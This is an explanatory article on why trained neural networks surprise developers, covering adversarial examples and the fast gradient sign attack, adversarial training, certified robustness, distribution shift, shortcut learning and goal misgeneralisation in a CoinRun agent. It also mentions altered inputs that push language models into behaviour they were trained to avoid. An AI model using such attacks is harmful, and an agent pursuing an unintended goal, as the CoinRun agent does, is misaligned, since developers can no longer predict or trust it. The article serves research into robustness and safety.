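# Blind spots in deep neural networks and how well developers can predict advanced autonomous systems

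## Why a trained network can surprise the people who built it

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. Such networks recognise faces, transcribe speech and write software, and most of what people now call artificial intelligence runs on them. Their developers (the people or companies that design, train and release a system) choose the examples and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network to do well on that measure. The developers don't write rules for telling a cat from a dog, or a sound argument from a bad one. Networks can therefore do things that nobody knows how to spell out, and a developer who wrote every line of the code may still not know what the finished system will do with a particular input.

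### How training produces behaviour

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits. Its input is 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in an image, and its output is ten numbers, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Two layers of 100 units lie between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. In symbols, a layer turns its input x into σ(Wx + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants and σ is the curve. "Deep" means that several such layers feed one into the next. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. This network has about 90,000 of them, and another in the same paper has about a billion.

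The network's parameters start out random, and so do its answers. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how bad an answer is. The network's ten outputs are probabilities that add up to one, and a common loss is −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct digit. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Backpropagation calculates, for every parameter at once, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. The training program then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the examples until the loss stops falling, so nobody chooses the value of any individual parameter.

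A programmer who wants a payroll program to withhold tax writes a rule for it, and a colleague who doubts the result can read that rule. A neural network's code contains instructions for multiplying, adding and adjusting, which look much the same whether the network reads digits or plays chess. The network's behaviour comes from its parameters. Szegedy and colleagues write that because training discovers the computation automatically, the result can be hard to interpret.

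Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that mathematics and code specify a network completely, so there is no gap between the theory and the object as there is in physics. Anyone who holds the parameters can compute the exact probabilities for any one input by running the network. But nobody has a general way to predict its behavior across all the inputs that nobody has run. Nguyen gives three reasons: networks have up to trillions of parameters, they nest functions deep inside other functions, and real data are too messy to fit the assumptions under which theorems are provable. Researchers have found some regularities. For instance, more computing power tends to improve performance, and retraining a network on new data tends to make it lose what it had learned before. But these regularities are mostly reliable only in settings close to the ones where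 researchers found them.

### What a test can establish

The small digit network made no errors on its training images. That is weak evidence of skill, because a network with enough parameters can memorise them. Developers therefore keep back some examples, called the held-out test set, and measure the error on those. This network misread 1.64% of them, about one in sixty. Generalisation means success on inputs that were absent from training, and by that standard the network had learned to read digits.

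A large test set gives a good estimate of a network's error rate in use only if the test images come from the same distribution as the images the network will meet in use. A distribution is the range of inputs a system meets, together with how often each kind occurs. If the network was trained and tested on tidy scans but now receives photographs of crumpled envelopes, the estimate is no longer reliable, and the true error rate could be almost anything.

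A test result is an average, even when the distribution of inputs stays the same. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are roughly 10^1888 possible images of this size, nearly all of them meaningless static, and any test set can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A network can score above 98% and still fail on every input in whole regions of that space, provided that inputs from those regions rarely turn up by chance. A blind spot is a region of possible inputs where a system fails although its ordinary test results give no sign of it.

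A network's confidence, the probability it attaches to its answer, can reliably signal possible errors only if it is calibrated: of all the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, advisers to the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, listed better calibration as a research need in its 2015 report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted systems that could distinguish predictions very likely to be right from those that rest on confusing data and might be badly wrong. Better calibration would help, but it is an average, so a network can be well calibrated over a whole test set and still be confidently wrong about a small class of inputs that the test set hardly covers.

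### Language models and agents

A language model is a network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It generates text by running repeatedly, with each chosen word added to the input for the next run. It is first trained on enormous amounts of text with the same −log p loss, where the correct answer is the word that actually came next.

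Developers then adjust the model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, they continue the training on a smaller set of examples, chosen to show the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts without being given a correct answer, a person or a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. This matters for prediction because the scores only rank results and don't show the model a method, as examples do. A method that no developer thought of therefore earns the same reward as the intended one if it scores as well.

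An agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many actions, using earlier results to choose each one. Usually, a program gives a language model the task, carries out whatever command the model writes, adds the outcome to the text and runs the model again. In 2015, Open Philanthropy envisioned a more explicit design, in which the system would list the possible actions, use a model of the world to estimate the consequences of each, score the actions and take the best. Developers of today's agents do not need to build those parts separately. Any planning the agent does is learned in training, so reading the code will not reveal it. The loop adds another difficulty, because the agent's actions help determine the distribution of its later inputs.

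### The dispute between Wiener and Samuel

People were arguing about machines that surprise their programmers well before neural networks worked. In IBM's journal in July 1959, Samuel, a computer scientist at the company, described a program that learned to play checkers. He wanted machines to learn because programmers otherwise had to specify every method of solution in minute detail, which was slow and expensive. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position by a weighted sum of features, such as the advantage in pieces. It then worked backwards from those scores, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine. Samuel supplied the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features whose proper weights he did not know. The program found weights by playing, and after eight or ten hours of machine time it played better than he did.

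Samuel set one thing by hand, the sign of the term for piece advantage. He noted that if he reversed it, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose. So Samuel had supplied the program's goal, but he and Norbert Wiener disagreed about whether he had also supplied its skill.

Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He cited checkers programs like Samuel's, which beat the people who programmed them. Their tactics could be "quite unforeseen", and even the way they weighted their strategy was original.

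Wiener granted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but that understanding may come too late. If a machine works faster than its operators can follow, they may have a working off switch but lack the information that would lead them to use it. A bottle factory instructed to maximise output can ruin its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it months ago. A machine that has learned war from war games, under rules of victory that differ from what the country wants, may achieve victory under those rules even as the country is destroyed.

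Samuel's answer appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960. *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, on Today in Science History, reproduces an extract in which he insisted that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. Four years later the program was beating him consistently, and he had not changed his mind. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports his explanation that the machine's memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

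That explanation supports most of Wiener's argument, because an analysis that takes years cannot help someone predict the machine's next move. Wiener did not deny that the programmer's rules caused everything the machine did. Much of the disagreement is about what "put in" means. Samuel is right if it covers whatever follows from the rules and the record of play, but then he would be right about any program, however surprising. If it covers only what the programmer knew, Samuel's own program is a counterexample, since he did not know its weights.

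Samuel also made a more substantive claim, which has aged badly. According to Burck, he held that a machine will do nothing until somebody has shown it how, that showing it takes a higher order of understanding than the machine will have, and that human control would therefore grow along with human understanding. He allowed for an exception in principle, a machine as complex as the brain, but guessed that building a reasonable copy was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Today's networks are not copies of a brain, but they descend from the "neural-net approach" that Samuel had put aside in 1959 as far from practical, in favour of programs for which a person picks the features. In a modern network, training finds the features as well as the weights, and developers have built very capable systems without first understanding much about how they work.

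In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on an earlier paper by Wiener and called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". That was a fair verdict for the computers of 1981, which mostly ran instructions people had written out for them. The worry revived with machine learning. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) used a line from Wiener's article as an epigraph to what he presented as a formal proof.

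### Blind spots and bridges

The idea of a blind spot is much more recent. In a section of their 2013 paper titled "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes almost too small to see can make a network mislabel an image it had classified correctly. Wiener's checkers machine succeeded by means its programmer had not foreseen, whereas a network with a blind spot fails where its developer had every reason to expect success. Each kind of surprise can become more or less common independently of the other, so an argument about one does not automatically apply to the other.

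Both bear on a comparison that Open Philanthropy drew in 2015 between bridges and highly capable agents. Engineers can establish that a bridge is safe because they know its materials well and it has to do one job in a limited range of conditions. Open Philanthropy found it unclear how anyone could do the same for an agent that acts in a wide variety of circumstances and may learn and run too fast for trial and error to be a workable way to manage it. Wiener made a similar point about speed. Although the report doesn't mention it, the comparison also depends on engineers being able to infer how a bridge will behave under loads they haven't tested. A bridge that holds at ten tonnes and at twenty will hold at fifteen, so a few tests and some theory cover every load in between. Blind spots are a reason to doubt that a network that works on the tested cases will also work on similar ones.

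Open Philanthropy called its work a shallow investigation and was unsure when advanced autonomous agents would exist, or whether useful non-agent tools would arrive first. The tools did arrive first, and by late 2026 agents browse the web, buy things for their users and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. How accurately can developers predict what such an agent will do, and does prediction get harder as the agent becomes more capable?

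## Small changes to an input that make a network fail

Test images rarely fall in a network's blind spots, so researchers search for these spots instead of drawing more test images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, by searching for a change that makes the system fail. Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers, networks that assign each image to one class from a fixed list, because changes to an image are easy to measure.

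### The search for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues stated the search as a precise problem. Write an image as a list x of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the class the network assigns to it. Pick a wrong class l. The task is then to find the change r that

minimises ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value in x + r between 0 and 1.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) instead. The first term penalises large changes, and the second falls as the network assigns more probability to the wrong class. They adjusted the constant c to get the wrong answer with the smallest change they could. The procedure resembles training, except that it holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels.

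Researchers found small changes that made the network fail for every network and every image they tried. Their changes caused AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, to label a random selection of photographs as ostriches. The typical change to a pixel was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. On a small digit-recognition network, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images from 100% to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on those images. Noise of size 1, which left the digits barely readable, reduced accuracy to about 50%.

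The altered images also caused errors in networks that weren't used to create them. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits in half, trained a network on each half, and altered test images to make one network fail. The other network misread 5.9% of these images, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. This effect was small, but when they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. So the failures don't just result from the accidents of one training run, and someone can attack a network without having its parameters.

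Szegedy and colleagues suggested that a network can generalise well despite these failures because they lie in "pockets", which are extremely improbable yet present near virtually every test case. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. There is a fraction as close as you like to any number, but a number picked at random is almost never a fraction. They said they did not have a deep understanding of how often such images appear.

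### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation. A single unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the weights are w and the inputs change by η, the sum changes by the total of the products wᵢηᵢ. If no input may change by more than a small amount ε, the sum rises most when every input with a positive weight goes up by ε and every input with a negative weight goes down by ε, or η = ε sign(w). Each input then adds ε|wᵢ|, for a total of εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights. When n is large, this total can be large even if the change to each input is too small to notice.

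Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, every weight has size 0.1, and each input may change by 0.01. Changing one input moves the output by at most 0.001, but if all the changes push the output in the same direction, it moves by 10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

If a tester changes every input by the same 0.01 but chooses up or down at random, most of the effects on the output cancel. The typical size of a sum of n random effects grows with √n rather than n, so the output typically moves by 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, a hundredth of the worst case. Even a billion random attempts would almost certainly never move it by more than 0.7. If the output must move by 5 to change the classifier's answer, someone who knows the signs of the weights needs only half of the permitted change. The random tester will report that the same classifier is completely stable.

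A deep network isn't a single sum, but over small distances it may behave much like one. Let J be the loss for image x with its correct label. For a small change η, the loss goes up by approximately the sum of each ηᵢ times the slope of J with respect to pixel i. This has the same form as before, with slopes in place of weights, so the worst change is

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ),

where ∇ₓJ is the list of slopes. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. Backpropagation gives all the slopes in a single pass, so the method needs one step where the earlier search needed many. The results in the table are for test images altered in this way.

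| Network | Images | Largest change per pixel | Error rate | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, no hidden layers | Handwritten digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Deep network | Handwritten digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Deep network | Small photographs | 0.1 (on a rescaled range) | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A change of 0.25 is visible, but people still read the digits easily because each pixel is essentially either ink or blank. GoogLeNet, a larger network for photographs, gave a wrong answer after a change of 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can store. The last column shows that confidence is a poor warning of these errors, since the deep networks were almost always wrong and nearly certain of their answers. The linear classifier also failed, so the failure doesn't depend on depth.

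### Four explanations

The pockets explanation and the linear explanation both account for why random sampling misses these failures, but they differ about the shape of the region where the network fails. If the failures were scattered as finely as fractions on the number line, the network's answer should flip back and forth as an image moves steadily in one direction. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit in the direction given by their method and found that the wrong answers were stable over a wide, continuous range. Random sampling misses this range because a random step almost never heads towards it. They also found that different networks often make the same mistake. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Scattered pockets would not explain this agreement, but the linear explanation would,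 because networks that have learned similar weights should be sensitive to changes in similar directions.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a contrasting design, a network whose units respond only to inputs near a stored pattern. It misread 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. Low confidence can therefore signal errors in networks like this. But these networks generalise poorly, and the researchers could not train deeper versions well. They concluded that the near-linear behaviour that makes networks easy to train also makes them vulnerable to small changes in their inputs.

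Linearity explains why a network might be sensitive to a pattern spread thinly over thousands of pixels, but not why training should make the network depend on patterns that mean nothing to a person. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

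In their main experiment, the researchers slightly altered a training image, say of a dog, so that an ordinary network called it a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this for an entire training set, choosing the new labels at random in one version. To a person, the pictures look almost unchanged and the labels look wrong. A new network trained on this set still did well on ordinary, unaltered photographs with correct labels. Since the visible content didn't help it learn the labels, the network must have learned from the small alterations, and what it learned must also be present in ordinary photographs of cats. In a companion experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by a network that resists attack. Ordinary training on those images produced a network that was also considerably resistant.

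This is strong evidence that non-robust features exist and that networks use them. It does not show that they cause every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues say so, citing another researcher's attack that does not use them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the remaining cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of parameters. Retraining the network might remove these bugs, but it would not remove non-robust features, because those are in the data.

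A more recent proposal concerns how networks store what they have learned. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features if it gives each feature a direction, a particular pattern of activity across the units, and lets the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works well when few features are present at once. If h is the layer's activity, aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1, then the network reads off feature j as

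vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summing over every feature i other than j.

The sum is interference from the other features. It is small on ordinary inputs because most of the aᵢ are zero. An attacker can make it large by weakly activating many features whose overlaps all push the sum in the same direction. These small effects add up just as they did across the 10,000 inputs, but here they occur inside the network.

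Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that pass 100 features through 20 units. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature was present, and found that vulnerability to attack closely tracked superposition. Training the toy networks to resist attack also reduced superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the arrangement of directions to calculate the best attack in advance. Attacks then found by search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Attacks built for one network succeeded on another 5% of the time when the two arranged their features differently, and up to 98% of the time when the arrangements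 were alike.

The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Nobody can turn superposition up or down in them, so Gorton and Lewis could show only that, by an indirect measure, networks trained to resist attack seem to have less of it. Stevinson and colleagues found the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers, but describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that a formula for the attack does not by itself establish the cause.

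In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the whole region of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random static and adjusted the pixels until the network was more than 90% confident that the image showed, for example, a cat. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so it can vary in at most 3,072 directions. The "cat" images of an ordinary network varied in about 3,060, while real photographs of any one class varied in about 10 by the same measure. Most of the network's "cat" images still look like static. If the region for every class extends in almost every direction, then an image of a dog is likely to be very close to an image that the network classifies as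 a cat.

The theory predicts that networks with smaller regions are harder to attack, and Salvatore and colleagues confirmed this across 18 networks. Even the most robust of them had regions of about 250 dimensions. This is a correlation, though, and training a network to resist attack could change both the size of its regions and its robustness without one causing the other.

The linear, feature, superposition and geometric accounts are largely compatible. Thousands of small effects can add up because the network is nearly linear, those effects may exist because they help with ordinary images, and superposition may multiply them. Experiments show that particular mechanisms can produce adversarial examples, but nobody has measured how much each contributes in a large network. If Ilyas and colleagues are mostly right, making a network robust means making it ignore information that helps it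 on ordinary tests, so developers should expect to lose some accuracy.

### Training on the attacks

The most successful practical defence is adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training examples. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

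The inner part finds the most damaging change δ to each image x, and the outer part adjusts the network to give the correct label y anyway. Developers usually approximate the inner part with several small gradient-sign steps, pulling the image back within the permitted limit after each one. They have to repeat this throughout training, because changing the parameters changes which attacks work. With ten steps per image, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

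Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network in this way using their one-step attack, and its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When it was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Training on images with random noise of the same size hardly helped, and error rates on attacked digits were 86.2% and 90.4% with two kinds of noise. Random noise is poor at both finding and repairing the weakness because the effects of its small changes cancel out.

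A low error rate against one attack may only mean that the attack was weak. Stronger attacks later broke many proposed defences. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly under every permitted change. No one can try every change, so published figures are upper limits. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on every network to make the published figures comparable.

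*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 networks from that leaderboard. One of the leaderboard's standard benchmarks is CIFAR-10, the small colour photographs that Salvatore and colleagues used, divided into ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. When an attack can change each colour value by at most 8 of the 255 steps, the best network classifies 75.28% of images correctly, about 18 points lower than its 93.6% on unaltered images. The best undefended network gets 99.5% of unaltered images right. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the limit is half as large, and the best network scores 62.12% under attack and 78.80% without.

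These figures are from July 2026, but the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Progress before then was slow. According to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in six years. The defence also makes networks less accurate on unaltered images, as the feature theory predicts. Bunzel found that defended networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images than undefended networks of the same or similar design. Many of these comparisons used a similar design because no exact match was available, but the average difference for exact matches was about the same, at 7.9 points.

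### Guarantees around a single image

Adversarial training leaves open the possibility of a better attack. Certified robustness rules it out within some distance of a given input, by proof.

One way to rule out adversarial examples near an input is to calculate an upper limit on how much each layer can magnify a change. If the product of these limits is small enough, no such examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues calculated the limits for AlexNet's eight layers, but the product is about 790,000, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. Other methods check exactly whether any permitted change alters the network's answer, but as of 2019 they had not worked on networks beyond moderate size.

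Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the problem by changing the classifier. To classify an image x, their method makes many copies of it, adds different random noise to each copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ at every pixel. Suppose the network assigns the noisy copies to the top class with probability p_A and to the runner-up with probability p_B. Then no change shorter than

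R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64. More noise or a clearer majority gives a larger radius.

Random noise is bad at finding attacks, but it can give a guarantee here because the guarantee applies to the vote, and vote shares can't change abruptly. If someone alters the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves slightly, and the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. For two classes, the proof bounds how many votes the top class could lose when the cloud moves by a distance d. The loss is greatest for a network with a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. In that case, the top class keeps a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) of the votes, where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. This is still a majority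 as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R when there are two classes.

The proof assumes nothing about the network, so the method works for networks of any size. In practice nobody can calculate p_A exactly, so the method estimates it from a large sample of noisy copies. This makes the guarantee extremely likely to hold, but not certain. The sampling also makes each classification take much more computation.

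The certified radii are small. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The version that reached 49% at 0.5 classified 67% of unaltered images correctly. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, alters each value by about a third of one brightness step. The attacks on the leaderboard may change every value by four steps, which makes the whole change twelve times as long.

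Still, a certificate covers every image near a particular one, which no amount of testing can do because there are too many to test. This resembles the assurance engineers have about a bridge, but it is narrower because it applies only to images close to one the developer already has.

### Larger networks, and the comparison with people

More capable systems are usually larger and trained on more data, so it matters whether scale removes the weakness. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10 and up to 100 million similar artificial images. They fitted a formula in which the loss falls steadily as parameters and training images are added, towards a minimum that neither can lower. The formula predicted the loss well on data not used to fit it, and helped them train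 a network with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, then a record. Scale therefore helps, but the formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. Ordinary accuracy on the same images is already close to 100%.

Results look better for cruder changes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image networks on pictures with visible alterations, such as patterned masks, added objects, noise and changes of artistic style. Attack success rates were about 13 points lower for networks with ten times as many parameters, and about 3 points lower for networks with ten times as much training data. The larger networks also tended to have more training data, so the two effects are hard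 to separate. The tests did not search for the smallest harmful change, so they measure how networks handle unfamiliar inputs as much as how they handle adversarial examples.

People can be fooled by altered images too, which is one objection to the whole subject. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this because their formula predicted a ceiling on accuracy. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three members of the team tried to classify those images themselves. Their accuracy was on average 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. If they had classified all the other test images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling. It makes little sense to count some of these images against the network. Some no longer showed anything recognisable, and others showed a different animal, so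 people and the network confidently agreed on the same "wrong" answer.

The objection is partly right, because published figures make the best networks look somewhat worse than they are, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. After Bartoldson and colleagues removed 727 images that they judged invalid, the network scored 79.49% and people scored 96.46%. The people were three team members, which is a very small sample. The comparison also disadvantages the network, since the attacks were designed against it and the people only saw the results. Nobody can calculate the slopes of a person's visual system and search for the worst image, so how people would do against an attack designed for them is unknown. Earlier experiments show that images made using ordinary networks can mislead people who have only a moment to look, and that images designed against robust networks can mislead people even with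 extra time.

The more important difference for developers is that an undefended network fails on images that look entirely normal, so looking at the image gives them no reason to expect a failure. The images that fool people in these experiments tend to look ambiguous or like something else, so a person checking them can often understand the mistake.

Searches have also found this weakness in Go programs stronger than any human, and it persists in language models, where altered inputs can still produce behaviour that developers have trained the models to avoid. The evidence on scale is less encouraging for language models than for image models. Zimmerli and colleagues cite research in which larger language models were not consistently more robust and, for a model of a given size, extra computing power helped attackers more than defenders. The same research found that larger models gained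 more from defensive training, so the advantage could eventually shift to defenders.

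## Failures on unfamiliar inputs

Networks also fail when nobody is attacking them, because real-world inputs often differ from the training examples. For most developers, this problem is more common than attacks, since almost every system eventually runs in conditions that its test set did not include.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system is trained or tested on and the data it encounters in use. The inputs may look different, some kinds of input may become more or less common, or the correct answer for the same input may change.

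Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied shifts in which the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the probability of each answer given the input, P(y|x), stays the same. For instance, they trained a network on product photographs of furniture and tested it on clip art. A drawing of a chair is unfamiliar to that network, but the correct answer is still "chair".

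A change in how common different inputs are can cause errors even when each input resembles the training data. Suppose half the scans in a training set show a disease, and a certain shadow is nine times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. A well-trained network will give a scan with that shadow a 90% probability of disease. If a hospital then uses the network to screen the public, and one person in a hundred is sick, the network will still output 90% for a scan with the shadow, although the true probability is about 8%.

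The relation between input and answer can change too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. In use, the network sees each lesion before a doctor has marked it, so the absence of ink no longer suggests that the lesion is harmless. More training images of the same sort would not help, because a network has to use the ink to get the best possible test score.

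### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In the paper's simplest experiment, the researchers trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training images was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same layout. When the researchers changed the layout so that position no longer indicated the shape, the network did no better than guessing (50%).

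At least three rules fit the training images: shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Test images with the same layout can't show which one the network learned, and nothing in the data indicates that people care about shape. Training found a rule that scores well, as it was supposed to. The network's design affects which rule that is. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, could not have used position in this way. Developers can therefore rule out some shortcuts in advance if they think of them.

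Shortcuts in real data are harder to foresee. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. They argued that larger datasets would not remove opportunities for such shortcuts. Scale still seems to help, since Zimmerli and colleagues found that larger image networks were harder to fool with visible changes.

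### Equal test scores, different failures

If a shortcut is the best available rule, every network trained on the same data should learn it and fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues studied a different problem. A training procedure can produce many networks with equally good test scores, and nothing in the data determines which one the developer gets. They call such a procedure underspecified.

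They illustrate the idea with an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β per day and stay infectious for an average of D days. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. It is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 5% with the second.

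To look for the same effect in deep networks, the researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and other random choices in training. The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network that had already been trained on 300 million images. The table gives each group's average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between networks in percentage points.

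| Test images | 50 standard networks | 30 larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The standard networks' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on unaltered ones. Within each group, a network's score on unaltered images poorly predicted its score on the altered images. The average score fell by much more than the scores differed from each other, so underspecification explains why the copies differ but not why they all do badly. The larger networks were far more accurate, but their scores still varied even though they shared most of their training.

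The same thing happened when D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only random choices. The networks' performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the ordinary test set. Two networks with nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types had clearly different calibration on the new one. A developer who checks that a network's confidence is reliable in one clinic therefore can't assume it will be reliable in another.

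Developers can at least look for the problem by training several copies and comparing their answers. Pairs of the standard networks disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet images and 51% of the images with unusual settings. This check is expensive for the largest models because developers must pay to train each copy.

### A skilled agent with the wrong target

Unlike classifiers, agents can fail through goal misgeneralisation, in which they remain skilled in unfamiliar conditions but pursue a goal their developers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations.

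Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. The researchers trained it on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the far right, generally ignoring the coin.

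Even after seeing this, an observer could easily misjudge the agent's goal. It might have learned to go right, or to reach the wall where the coin used to be. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The training method also produces a "critic", which estimates future reward, and its estimate was highest just before the wall. A developer who used the critic to predict the agent's next move would have expected the agent to stop there.

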